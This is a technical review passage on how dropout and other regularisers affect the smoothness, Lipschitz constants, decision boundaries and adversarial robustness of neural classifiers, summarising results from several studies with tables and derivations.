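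Many image classifiers do not drop pixels. For CIFAR-10, Hinton and colleagues applied dropout only to the last hidden layer, which reduced the test error from 16.6% to 15.6%. On ImageNet, dropout in the sixth layer reduced it from 48.6% to 42.4%. In both networks the convolutional layers came before the layer with dropout, and the penalty did not directly limit how steeply they responded to the image. Dropout could still make the scores smoother, because the later layers may become less sensitive and the fitted function simpler, but testing this requires measurements on trained networks.

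## Measured effects of dropout on smoothness

At least four groups have trained networks with and without dropout and measured how the networks respond to changed inputs. Dropout did little to help networks withstand attacks under ordinary training. It helped most when combined with a training method that already penalises changes in the network's scores.

### Ordinary and robust training

Yang and colleagues made the most detailed comparison in 2020. They trained a wide 40-layer convolutional network with and without dropout, using a dropout rate of 0.5 on SVHN and 0.2 on CIFAR-10. On the test images, they computed the empirical Lipschitz constant for changes of up to 0.031 in each pixel value, and the accuracy under a ten-step attack with the same limit.

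They repeated the comparison with three robust training methods. Adversarial training uses only altered images. Their version of robust self-training combines the losses on original and altered images. TRADES adds a penalty, weighted by β, when the network's outputs for an original image and its altered version differ. Each cell below gives the value without dropout, then with it.

| Training | SVHN, Lipschitz constant | SVHN, robust accuracy | CIFAR-10, Lipschitz constant | CIFAR-10, robust accuracy |
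|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 149.8 → 152.4 | 2.7% → 1.5% | 425.7 → 384.5 | 0% → 0% |
| Adversarial | 16.5 → 11.7 | 54.2% → 57.9% | 26.2 → 31.6 | 43.5% → 43.1% |
| Robust self-training | 23.2 → 17.6 | 51.4% → 55.2% | 23.8 → 34.5 | 41.8% → 40.2% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 10.2 → 5.0 | 54.4% → 62.4% | 22.4 → 14.7 | 46.6% → 49.0% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 5.2 → 3.3 | 58.1% → 63.2% | 13.1 → 8.1 | 48.6% → 52.3% |

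Under ordinary training, dropout lowered the constant by about 10% on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 2% on SVHN. The CIFAR-10 reduction was small compared with the sixteenfold reduction from adversarial training without dropout, and it did not improve robust accuracy. On SVHN, dropout cut the ordinary test error by about a fifth, from 4.15% to 3.34%, without making the network smoother.

With TRADES, dropout lowered the constant by a third to a half on both datasets, and robust accuracy rose by 2 to 8 percentage points. Dropout also made networks smoother on SVHN with the other two robust methods, but on CIFAR-10 it raised the constant by 20% with adversarial training and by 45% with robust self-training.

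Dropout raised the local Lipschitz constant in three of the ten comparisons reported by Yang and colleagues, although they write that it lowers the constant "of all methods". The claim in their introduction that dropout "sometimes" makes the classifiers smoother fits the results better. Each value comes from a single training run, so the 2% rise on SVHN could easily be chance.

The results also show that, where dropout helped, it did so by reducing overfitting. For TRADES with β = 3 on SVHN, dropout raised robust accuracy on test images from 54.4% to 62.4% and lowered it on training images from 87.7% to 70.3%. The training figures are calculated by adding the gap between training and test accuracy, which Yang and colleagues report, to the test accuracy. Without dropout, the network had learned to resist attacks on its training images in ways that did not carry over to new images.

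Dropout can narrow the gap between training and test accuracy without improving test accuracy. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it lowered robust accuracy on the training images from 93.5% to 87.1%, while robust accuracy on the test images stayed at about 43%.

The architecture that Yang and colleagues used could have been far more robust. It reached a robust accuracy of 99.99% on CIFAR-10 when they also trained it on the test images, but their best combination of TRADES and dropout, trained without those images, reached 52.3%. Dropout therefore provided only a small part of the robustness that the missing examples would have added.

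### Steepness at the training images and beyond

Khromov and Singh trained ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 at dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.4. They applied dropout before every residual block (a group of layers with a shortcut around it) and before the last layer. Their lower bound on the Lipschitz constant fell as the dropout rate rose.

This is more consistent evidence of smoothing than Yang and colleagues' two ordinary networks provide, but the lower bound depends on the single steepest training image. Khromov and Singh also plotted the Jacobian norms of ResNets on CIFAR-10 and found a long tail, so these networks were fairly smooth around most images and much steeper around a few. The bound could therefore fall because a network became smoother around those few images alone.

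The networks with high dropout rates may also have been smoother partly because they had made less progress in training. Dropout usually slows down the fitting of the training data, and all the ResNet20 networks trained for 500 epochs, or passes through the training set. In other experiments, Khromov and Singh found that the lower bound keeps rising as training goes on. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it grew roughly as the 0.29th power of the number of epochs, so doubling the training raised it by about 22%.

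Both experiments measured smoothness only at or near real images. Loukas, Poiitis and Jegelka (2021), in *What training reveals about neural network complexity*, used dropout to reach further. Their starting point is that the first layer computes $W_1x+b_1$, so a change to the constants $b_1$, called the bias, affects the rest of the network in the same way as a change to the input. For a network with a single output $f$,

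$$\nabla_x f=W_1^{\top}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lVert\nabla_x f\rVert\le\lVert W_1\rVert\,\Bigl\lVert\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_1}\Bigr\rVert.$$

A step of gradient descent moves $b_1$ by the product of the learning rate, the slope of the loss with respect to $f$, and the last factor in this formula. Anyone who observes this step can therefore work out how steep the network is at the current image. Suppose the bias moves by 0.02 when the learning rate is 0.01 and the slope of the loss is 0.5. The last factor is then $0.02/(0.01\times0.5)=4$, and if $W_1$ has a spectral norm of 2, the output changes by at most 8 per unit of distance near that image.

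Without dropout, this calculation covers only the flat facets of the network's output that contain a training image. Each facet corresponds to one combination of active units, and dropout makes training use many more combinations. Loukas and colleagues prove that if the bias changes only in small steps late in training with a dropout rate of 0.5, the global Lipschitz constant is also small. Their bound grows with the logarithm of the number of hidden units, which is 6.9 for 1,000 units and 13.8 for a million. By comparison, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can grow exponentially with depth.

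The theorem requires strong conditions, including that every path through the network that some input can activate is also active for at least one training image. This excludes the most worrying case, a unit that stays off for all the training images but responds steeply to other inputs. The proof also uses an unusual form of dropout, which turns units off only at the end of the forward pass. More importantly, the theorem is about how much an observer can infer from training with dropout, and it doesn't show that dropout makes the steps smaller or the network smoother. In their main experiments, Loukas and colleagues varied the difficulty of the task rather than the dropout rate.

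### The amount of decision boundary

Burfitt and colleagues measured the decision boundary directly, so their results do not depend on the size of the scores. They applied dropout to the last hidden layer at rates from 0 to 0.5 and trained ten networks at each setting. They estimated how much boundary lies close to the training images (TrainBvol) and how much lies between the classes (LAdvBvol). One of their datasets was Fashion MNIST, which contains greyscale images of clothing in the same format as MNIST.

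| Network | Dataset and optimiser | Epochs at rates 0 and 0.5 | Boundary near training images as the rate rises | Boundary between classes as the rate rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | MNIST, SGD | 200, 450 | Falls throughout | Rises |
| Convolutional | MNIST, Adam | 50, 125 | Lowest at 0.3 | Rises |
| Convolutional | Fashion MNIST, Adam | 50, 125 | Lowest near 0.3 | Rises slightly |
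| Convolutional | CIFAR-10, Adam | 30, 80 | Lowest at 0.2 to 0.3 | Rises slightly, with much noise |
| Fully connected | MNIST, SGD | 100, 100 | Lowest near 0.1 | Falls |
| Fully connected | MNIST, Adam | 70, 220 | Lowest near 0.1 | Rises |
| Fully connected | Fashion MNIST, Adam | 100, 100 | Falls throughout | Rises, then falls |
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10, Adam | 25, 50 | Rises and falls repeatedly | Rises and falls repeatedly |

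SGD is stochastic gradient descent, and Adam is a variant that adapts the step size for each weight.

In all four series of convolutional networks, those trained with a moderate dropout rate had less decision boundary near the training images than those trained without dropout. The amount was smallest at or slightly below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. These networks were therefore more locally constant around their training data, at least under random changes to the images. But the boundary between the classes grew, as if it had moved away from the images and become more folded in the gaps between them. Burfitt and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between the boundary's complexity at two scales.

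Longer training could also explain why the boundary between classes grew. Burfitt and colleagues chose the number of epochs so that each network came close to its best training accuracy, and in six of the eight series they trained for longer at higher dropout rates. The number of epochs stayed fixed in the other two series, both with fully connected networks. The boundary shrank in one of these and grew and then shrank in the other.

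The two fully connected series on MNIST used the same architecture and images, but with dropout the boundary between classes shrank under SGD and grew under Adam. The Adam networks also trained three times as long at a dropout rate of 0.5 as without dropout, whereas the SGD networks trained no longer. Either the optimiser or the difference in training time could have reversed the result. Khromov and Singh found that Adam produces much larger Lipschitz bounds than SGD, which makes the optimiser a plausible cause.

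Burfitt and colleagues also found that, on MNIST, the volume of the layer around the boundary near the training images grew more than proportionally with the layer's thickness, which they attribute to curvature. This disproportionate growth weakened as the dropout rate rose. Dropout may therefore flatten the boundary as well as move it, but they did not measure the curvature itself.

### Attacks on network monitoring

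In the most recent comparison, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) studied classifiers that label network traffic as benign or as one of several kinds of intrusion. They tested about 2,200 configurations with one to five hidden layers, 12 to 123 input features, three activation functions and three gradient-based attacks. For each configuration, they measured the attack success rate, the share of altered inputs that turned a correct prediction into a wrong one.

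Attacks succeeded about as often with a dropout rate of 0.5 as with no dropout, with no significant difference between the two. The success rate fell slightly for the deepest network, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped heavily. Depth and unit type had much larger effects, with attacks succeeding more often against deeper networks and less often against networks with ReLU units.

The result is weak evidence against a small effect of dropout, because the averages appear to pool different attack sizes and numbers of features. Both changed the success rate considerably, so pooling them widens the intervals. A large effect should still have been visible, but none was observed. Comparing each network with its own counterpart trained with dropout would be a more sensitive test.

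### Why the results differ

Much of the pattern makes sense if dropout mainly reduces overfitting. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, ordinary networks had a robust accuracy of zero on both training and test images from CIFAR-10. On SVHN, it was 3.5% on training images and 2.7% on test images. The networks had learned almost no robustness even on their training images, so dropout had almost none to carry over to new images. Dropout on hidden units penalises reliance on individual units, which need not make a network less sensitive to changes in the image.

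TRADES trains a network to keep its output steady near the training images, but without dropout much of this steadiness doesn't extend to the test images. Dropout can then improve smoothness by improving generalisation. If this is right, dropout is useful alongside a smoothness penalty but is a poor substitute for one.

This explanation does not cover adversarial training and robust self-training on CIFAR-10. Both left large gaps between results on training and test images, and dropout did not raise their robust accuracy. Dropout may have raised their Lipschitz constants by enlarging the scores. Both methods train the network to give the correct label on altered images, but they do not directly penalise changes in its output. Under adversarial training, dropout raised the constant by 20% and barely changed robust accuracy, as expected if it had enlarged the scores and left the boundary roughly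 where it was. Yang and colleagues do not report the score gaps that would confirm this.

The contrast between the datasets is also hard to interpret. The SVHN networks had a much higher dropout rate than the CIFAR-10 networks, and only the CIFAR-10 networks were trained on randomly cropped and mirrored images. This data augmentation reduces overfitting by itself, so it may have left less overfitting for dropout to reduce.

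The experiments also differ in training time. Khromov and Singh trained every network for the same number of epochs, which could exaggerate dropout's smoothing effect. Burfitt and colleagues usually gave networks with more dropout extra epochs, which could hide some of that effect. A fairer test would compare networks with several dropout rates that fit their training data equally well, and measure how far the test images lie from the decision boundary.

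### When dropout still helps

If dropout works by limiting overfitting, its value should depend on how often training reuses each example. The clearest evidence comes from language models, which predict missing or following words. Wei and colleagues found that on a large text corpus, dropout's gradient noise no longer helped, although its penalty still did.

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested dropout in models that see their training text only once. They trained BERT, which fills in missing words, on 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and two sizes of Pythia, which predicts the next token, on a larger collection. They compared no dropout with rates of 0.1 and 0.3, and tried applying dropout during only the first 35% of training.

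Without dropout, the models had a lower loss on held-out text, the Pythia models were better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the BERT models were better at answering questions after further training. Higher dropout rates did more harm, and using dropout only early in training did not remove the harm. This is probably because a model can hardly lower its loss by memorising when every batch is new, so dropout has little overfitting to prevent but still makes learning harder.

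In Mori and Mignacco's theory, the student network also sees a new example at every step, and dropout still helps when the labels are noisy. The next word in a text is often unpredictable, which is a kind of label noise, so the theory suggests that dropout should have helped here, but it did not. The theory concerns small networks with one hidden layer, and the benefit it predicts may not extend to large language models.

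Developers had already been reducing dropout. Liu and colleagues trace the usual rate from 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 in the language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5, while the developers of LLaMA, a later model, reported no dropout. Liu and colleagues kept dropout for further training on question answering, because that stage went through a small dataset more than once.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, studied such repeated training on scarce data. They continued training existing language models on a mixture of general text and 100 million tokens of mathematical text. With the total amount of training fixed, accuracy on mathematical problems kept improving as they raised the number of passes through the mathematical text from 1 to 30. In a longer run of up to 180 passes, accuracy peaked at around 50 passes and then fell sharply.

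The decline was uneven. On held-out text, the loss on the half of the tokens that were easiest to predict stayed near zero, while the loss on the hardest quarter fell at first and then rose. Wang and colleagues therefore masked some of the easy tokens in the input, replacing each with an average of the whole vocabulary, and masked more of them as training went on. With scarce data, this worked better than weight decay or ordinary dropout, which switches off hidden units, in models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

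Srivastava and colleagues found that dropout did not help on their smallest MNIST subsets. A network can have too few examples to benefit from dropout, so more repetition does not always make dropout more useful.

Most image classifiers in these comparisons were trained on the same data many times. Yang and colleagues trained for 60 epochs on SVHN and 120 on CIFAR-10, and Khromov and Singh trained for 500 epochs on CIFAR-10. The results for single-pass language models are therefore no reason to give up dropout on small image datasets, where it still lowered ordinary test error in several of these experiments.

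## How other regularisers change smoothness

A regulariser can lower a classifier's Lipschitz constant without moving the decision boundary, just by shrinking all the scores. To widen the region where the label stays the same, it has to increase the gap between scores relative to their slope. Some regularisers encourage this, while others only encourage smaller scores. They also differ in whether they act at the training images, near them, between them or across the whole input space.

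### Penalties on the weights

Weight decay adds a penalty, $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, that does not depend on any image or label. It still affects the scores for every input, because the same weights process every input. In a ReLU network without additive constants, multiplying the weights of all $l$ layers by $a$ multiplies every score by $a^l$. Shrinking the weights of a three-layer network by 10% therefore shrinks the scores by 27% without changing any predicted label.

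Weight decay penalises large weights, while the cross-entropy loss favours large gaps between class scores. Training with both therefore favours functions that produce large gaps with small weights. In a linear classifier the weights are the slope, so limiting their size leads to a wide margin, as Yang and colleagues note. In a deep network the slope depends on a product of many layers, so the connection between weight size and margin is much looser.

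Spectral regularisation adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_l\lVert W_l\rVert_2^2$ to the loss, where $\lVert W_l\rVert_2$ is the spectral norm of layer $l$'s weights. The product of these norms bounds the global Lipschitz constant, so the penalty also limits how sharply the network's output can change far from the data.

Dherin and colleagues found that geometric complexity fell as they strengthened either penalty. Khromov and Singh trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 at eight levels of weight decay, and their lower bound on the Lipschitz constant also fell as weight decay increased, with some noise. Both measures use the raw scores, so it is unclear from these results whether the decision boundary moved.

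A stricter approach is to fix the Lipschitz constant in advance, which limits how confident the network can be. Suppose that no score may change by more than 1 per unit of distance, and that two photographs from different classes lie 0.5 apart. The gap between the scores for those classes can change by at most 1 between the photographs, so the right class can lead by at best 0.5 on both. If there are only two classes, that lead gives the right class a probability of only 0.62. In some of their networks, Khromov and Singh limited the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants to 10 or 1, then multiplied the scores by 10 or 40, which restores confidence without moving the decision boundary.

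If only a layer's largest stretch is limited, the layer can still shrink every other direction, and differences between images can fade after many such layers. Orthogonal layers, for which $W^\top W=I$, avoid this by preserving all lengths. Luo and colleagues review ways to build them, including repeatedly applying the correction $W\to W\bigl(I+\tfrac12(I-W^\top W)\bigr)$. This moves a single weight of 0.8 towards 1, giving 0.944 after one step and 0.995 after two.

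A limit on the Lipschitz constant is useful only together with large score gaps. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) combines the two. A network converts the image into a shorter list of numbers, and a simple classifier compares that list with stored examples of each class. If the network stretches distances by at most $L$, and the label doesn't change within a distance $\epsilon$ of the list, then it doesn't change within $\epsilon/L$ of the original image.

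Khan and colleagues enforce the limit by adding Gaussian noise to training images and penalising the network when its output changes too much. The penalty therefore acts only near the training images, and the radius is an estimate rather than a guarantee. On MNIST, the combination kept about 53% accuracy under a multi-step attack of size 0.20, while networks without the limit failed almost completely.

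### Noise and gradient penalties

Training on noisy copies of the images amounts to a penalty on slopes. Let $\eta$ add independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every pixel value, and let $\ell(x)$ be the loss for image $x$ with its label held fixed. The second-order expansion used for dropout applies here too, with pixels in place of hidden units. Only the squared terms survive the averaging, which leaves a penalty of $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_j\partial^2\ell/\partial x_j^2$. In a ReLU network this is approximately

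$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_j J_j^\top HJ_j,$$

where $J_j$ lists how fast each score changes with pixel $j$, and $H$ is again the loss Hessian. If the loss is the sum of squared errors, $H=2I$ and the penalty averages $\sigma^2$ times the geometric complexity.

Noise penalises sensitivity to dark and bright pixels alike, unlike dropout on pixels. With cross-entropy loss, however, a network can avoid much of the penalty by scaling up its scores, as with dropout.

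Noise also moves images in mostly harmless directions, since the effects of random changes to many pixels largely cancel. Stronger noise moves them beyond the range where the approximation holds. At $\sigma=0.05$, nearly all the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image lie about 2.8 away from it in Euclidean distance, and training on them teaches the classifier to give the correct label at that distance. This can widen the region around the image where the label stays constant in random directions, but it gives little protection against an attacker.

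A Jacobian penalty targets the slopes directly. It adds

$$\frac{\lambda}{B}\sum_{x}\lVert\nabla_xf(x)\rVert_F^2$$

for each batch of $B$ training images, which is geometric complexity itself. In the experiments of Dherin and colleagues, a stronger penalty lowered geometric complexity and raised test accuracy on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Smaller scores also lower this penalty, so it need not widen anything.

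Gradient regularisation instead penalises the slope of the loss, $\lVert\nabla_x\ell\rVert^2$. By the chain rule, $\nabla_x\ell=J^\top(p-e_y)$, where $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities and $e_y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The penalty approaches zero when the network gives the correct class a probability near 1, even if its scores are steep. Like the Jacobian penalty, it also misses scores that are flat at a training image but change sharply a short distance away. Locally linear regularisation addresses this by searching within the permitted distance for the point where the loss differs most from a straight-line prediction, and penalising that difference.

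### Softer labels, blended images and flat minima

Label smoothing with strength $\alpha$ and $C$ classes sets the target probability to $1-\alpha+\alpha/C$ for the correct class and $\alpha/C$ for every other class. For $\alpha=0.1$ and ten classes, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01, and the loss is lowest when the correct class's score exceeds every other score by $\log(0.91/0.01)\approx4.5$. A larger gap raises the loss, so the gap stops growing. Label smoothing constrains the gap only at the training images and does not specify how far around them it should extend.

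Mixup trains on blends of two training images:

$$\tilde x=t\,x_i+(1-t)\,x_j,\qquad \tilde y=t\,y_i+(1-t)\,y_j,$$

where $t$ is random and the labels are lists of class probabilities. If the images belong to different classes, the ideal gap between the two scores is $\log\frac{t}{1-t}$, which is zero at the midpoint. Mixup therefore puts the decision boundary halfway between the images, as far as possible from both, and moves it in a way that smaller scores alone would not. But it does so only along lines between training images, and the shortest route to the boundary may run in a quite different direction. With the common choice of a Beta(0.2, 0.2) distribution for $t$, about two thirds of the blends also consist of at least 90% one image. The blended labels are a convention, since nobody has asked people what they see in such pictures.

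Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, looks for flat minima by minimising the worst loss under a small change to the weights:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}L(\theta+\epsilon).$$

Each step of sharpness-aware minimisation first moves the weights by $\rho\,\nabla L/\lVert\nabla L\rVert$, in the direction of increasing loss, then computes the gradient there and uses that gradient to update the original weights. The method doesn't alter the images, so any effect on smoothness in the input is indirect.

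Such an effect can arise through the link, described earlier, between changes to the image and changes to the first layer's weights. Let $g$ be the derivative of a score with respect to the layer's output $Wx$. The derivative with respect to the weights has size $\lVert g\rVert\lVert x\rVert$, and the derivative with respect to the image is $W^\top g$. Hence

$$\lVert\nabla_xf\rVert\le\frac{\lVert W\rVert_2}{\lVert x\rVert}\,\lVert\nabla_Wf\rVert.$$

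Making the score less sensitive to the weights also limits its slope with respect to the image, as long as $\lVert W\rVert_2$ does not grow. Dherin and colleagues prove a version of this result for all the layers together. In their experiments, penalising the squared slope of the loss with respect to the weights lowered geometric complexity.

Ordinary gradient descent implicitly applies a weak penalty of this kind, because steps of size $h$ approximately minimise $L+\frac h4\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$. As expected, larger learning rates and smaller batches lowered geometric complexity and raised test accuracy for 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10, even though all of them reached zero training loss.

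### Smoothness at several scales

Kim and Kratsios (2026) argue in *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum* that no single number can describe how smooth a classifier is. Their example is a zigzag line with slopes of $+1$ and $-1$. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 however many times it bends, and its second derivative is zero except at the corners, so neither measure distinguishes a few large bends from many tiny ones.

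Their alternative is to take equal steps away from an image and measure how much the margin bends. The margin $m$ is the correct class's score minus the best rival score, and the bend over two steps of $h$ is

$$m(x+2h)-2m(x+h)+m(x).$$

They repeat this for eight step lengths and divide by the network's average margin, so scaling all the scores doesn't change the result. Six CIFAR-10 networks differed by a factor of at most 1.3 at the longest steps, but by a factor of more than 10 at much shorter ones.

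The table gives their results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. The relative slope is the steepness of the margin at the test images, divided by the average margin. Fine roughness combines the bends for finely detailed noise over all step lengths, with more weight on short ones. Every network used weight decay, except in the row without it. Most figures are averages of three runs.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, Gaussian noise of 0.05 | Relative slope | Fine roughness |
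|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 69.4% | 10.4 | 0.18 |
| No weight decay | 92.5% | 76.3% | 4.7 | 0.10 |
| Label smoothing | 95.3% | 68.7% | 16.9 | 0.22 |
| Mixup | 95.9% | 73.1% | 16.6 | 0.37 |
| SAM | 96.0% | 67.5% | 6.3 | 0.15 |
| Jacobian penalty | 95.4% | 66.9% | 10.2 | 0.17 |
| Bend penalty | 95.3% | 82.5% | 7.4 | 0.06 |

The slope at the images is a poor guide to accuracy under noise. SAM cut the relative slope by 40% without making the network more accurate on noisy images. Label smoothing and mixup raised the slope by about the same amount, but only mixup seems to have improved accuracy under noise. Its gain on CIFAR-10 could be chance, because the mixup runs varied by three points either way, but mixup also raised accuracy under noise from 34.0% to 42.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 66.7% to 74.3% in a wider CIFAR-10 network. In a vision transformer, mixup made no difference.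 Label smoothing raised the transformer's relative slope from 4.4 to 18.8, but accuracy under noise stayed at 77%.

The results for label smoothing make sense if it shrinks the gaps more than the slopes. Mixup trains on points along the lines between pairs of images, which could make the label more stable over long distances even if the margin is steep at each image.

Weight decay appears to have made the margin steeper relative to its size. Removing it halved the relative slope and raised accuracy under noise by seven points, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by three points. This is compatible with Khromov and Singh's measurements of the raw scores, because weight decay could lower the slopes of those scores and shrink the gaps between them even more. The networks in this comparison also use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's signal during training. Shrinking the weights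 just before that step leaves the function unchanged, so weight decay on those weights acts mostly by changing how training proceeds.

Kim and Kratsios designed the bend penalty. During training, it takes two steps from each image in a random direction and penalises the squared bend in the margin divided by the step length. A margin that changes at a constant rate incurs no penalty, however steep it is. The method raised accuracy under noise by 8 to 18 points in all four combinations of network and dataset, while accuracy on unaltered images changed by between $-0.6$ and $+1.1$ points. Training took about 3.2 times as long.

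The comparison favours this method because it trains on random directions much like those in the noise test. The comparison also omits plain training on noisy images, which would have been a natural baseline. The tests used random noise and common image damage rather than adversarial attacks, so they show stability only in typical directions.

### Adversarial training and TRADES

Adversarial training replaces each image's loss with the worst loss nearby:

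$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_i\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\bigl(f(x_i+\delta),y_i\bigr).$$

A linear classifier with two classes shows why this widens the region of constant label. Let $g$ be the gap in favour of the correct class and $w$ the weights that determine it. The worst change lowers the gap by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, so the loss is

$$\log\bigl(1+e^{-(g-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1)}\bigr).$$

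Doubling the weights doubles both the gap $g$ and $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$. This lowers the ordinary training loss at every correctly classified image, but lowers the adversarial loss only where the label already holds throughout the permitted distance $\varepsilon$. Where an attacker can change the label, doubling the weights raises the adversarial loss, and the network has to increase the gap relative to the slope $\lVert w\rVert_1$. Inputs further than $\varepsilon$ from every training image do not affect the adversarial loss.

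TRADES separates accuracy from stability. It minimises

$$\ell\bigl(f(x),y\bigr)+\beta\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x+\delta)\bigr),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two lists of probabilities differ. The stability term is zero for a classifier with constant output, so a network can lower it by shrinking its scores as well as by moving the boundary. The accuracy term limits the shrinking.

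The table gives the full CIFAR-10 results from the 2020 comparison by Yang and colleagues, without dropout and for attacks of up to 0.031. In robust self-training, $\lambda$ is the weight on the altered images. The last column is again the sum of the test figure and the reported gap.

| Training | Lipschitz constant | Ordinary test accuracy | Robust accuracy, test | Robust accuracy, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
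| Ordinary | 425.7 | 93.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.5 | 80.7% | 21.3% | 25.3% |
| Locally linear regularisation | 94.7 | 91.4% | 22.1% | 26.6% |
| Robust self-training, λ = 0.5 | 20.7 | 85.1% | 39.6% | 75.8% |
| Robust self-training, λ = 1 | 23.2 | 84.6% | 40.9% | 82.2% |
| Robust self-training, λ = 2 | 23.8 | 83.9% | 41.8% | 85.3% |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 83.5% | 43.5% | 93.5% |
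| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.0 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 88.3% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 22.4 | 85.6% | 46.6% | 94.3% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 91.2% |

Gradient regularisation and adversarial training produced almost equally smooth networks by this measure, with constants of 28.5 and 26.2, but adversarial training gave twice the robust accuracy. The most likely reason is the score gap, which the constant leaves out. A gap that shrinks by 28 per unit of distance loses about 0.87 over a distance of 0.031. An attacker can then change the label of an image with a gap of 0.5, but not one with a gap of 2. Gradient regularisation can reach a low constant by shrinking the scores, and it does not involve testing whether the label stays the same under attack. Yang and colleagues do not report the gaps, so this explanation is an inference.

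In the reported results, only 25% of the training images kept the correct label under attack with gradient regularisation, compared with 93% with adversarial training. The gradient-regularised network had not learned to resist the attack even on the images it was trained on, so poor generalisation cannot be the main cause of its vulnerability.

A few images around which the scores change very steeply can also raise the constant. So can a change shared equally by every score, which leaves the predicted label the same. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with β = 1 had a higher constant than gradient regularisation (2,145 against 887) but also a higher robust accuracy (79.9% against 62.1%).

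More smoothness can reduce robustness. In a small MNIST network, raising β from 3 to 6 lowered the constant from 7.8 to 2.9, but robust accuracy fell from 96.7% to 93.7% and ordinary accuracy from 99.0% to 97.5%.

These robust accuracies are upper limits. Khan and colleagues report that a 2020 study by Croce and Hein retested 49 published defences with a stronger set of attacks. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one defence, and more than 30 points lower for eight. Yang and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a second attack, so the ranking of their methods is probably more reliable than the exact values.

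### Wider networks

Network size has a large effect on smoothness, though developers do not usually think of it as a regulariser. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10. In one series, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant rose from 148 at width 5 to 634 at width 7 and 756 at width 10, then fell to 172, 124 and 106 at widths 20, 30 and 40. The test loss in these experiments also rose to a peak and fell again, a pattern called double descent.

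The peak comes at about the size where the network can just fit all its training images. A narrower network cannot fit them all and learns a simpler function. A network of about that size has few ways to fit them and may need scores that change very steeply. A wider network has many ways, and training tends to find a smoother one. Dherin and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in geometric complexity when they widened an 18-layer network.

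Larger scores cannot be the whole explanation, because Khromov and Singh also found the peak with squared error, which ties the scores to targets of 0 and 1. Explicitly limiting the Lipschitz constant made the peak smaller. Greater depth had the opposite effect to greater width, with the lower bound growing roughly as the square of the depth in fully connected networks with at least two hidden layers.

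The effect of wrong labels also depends on network size. When Khromov and Singh shuffled a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels, the lower bound first rose, because the network's output had to change more sharply to fit the extra exceptions. It fell once there were too many wrong labels for the network to memorise. Dherin and colleagues found that geometric complexity only fell as they added label noise. The two studies used different networks and training schedules, and a network that stops training before it memorises the wrong labels doesn't need those sharp changes.

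### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing leaves the trained network alone and changes how it makes predictions. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, asks the network to label each copy, and returns the most common label. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label under the noise and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the vote cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

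$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution.

The formula is another form of the earlier radius $g/(2L)$. Moving the image by $d$ changes $p_A$ most when the decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the move, and $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ then changes by exactly $d/\sigma$. Each converted probability therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$ for any network. For $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the guaranteed radius is 0.32.

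Randomised smoothing acts at every input, and shrinking the scores cannot produce its guarantee, because the vote uses only labels. More noise raises $\sigma$, but it also obscures the image and can bring the probabilities of the two most likely labels, $p_A$ and $p_B$, closer together, so the network usually has to train on noisy images first. These probabilities are estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with high confidence. It is also weak when distance is measured by the largest change to any pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean radius of 0.32 allows a change of only about 1.5 brightness levels if every pixel value changes.

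### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The robust methods in the 2020 comparison lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8 to 10 points, and gradient regularisation lowered it by 13. The drop on Restricted ImageNet was 1 to 5 points. On MNIST, adversarial training raised the robust accuracy of a small network from 60% to 97% without reducing its ordinary accuracy. Khan and colleagues still describe a trade-off between robustness and accuracy in 2026.

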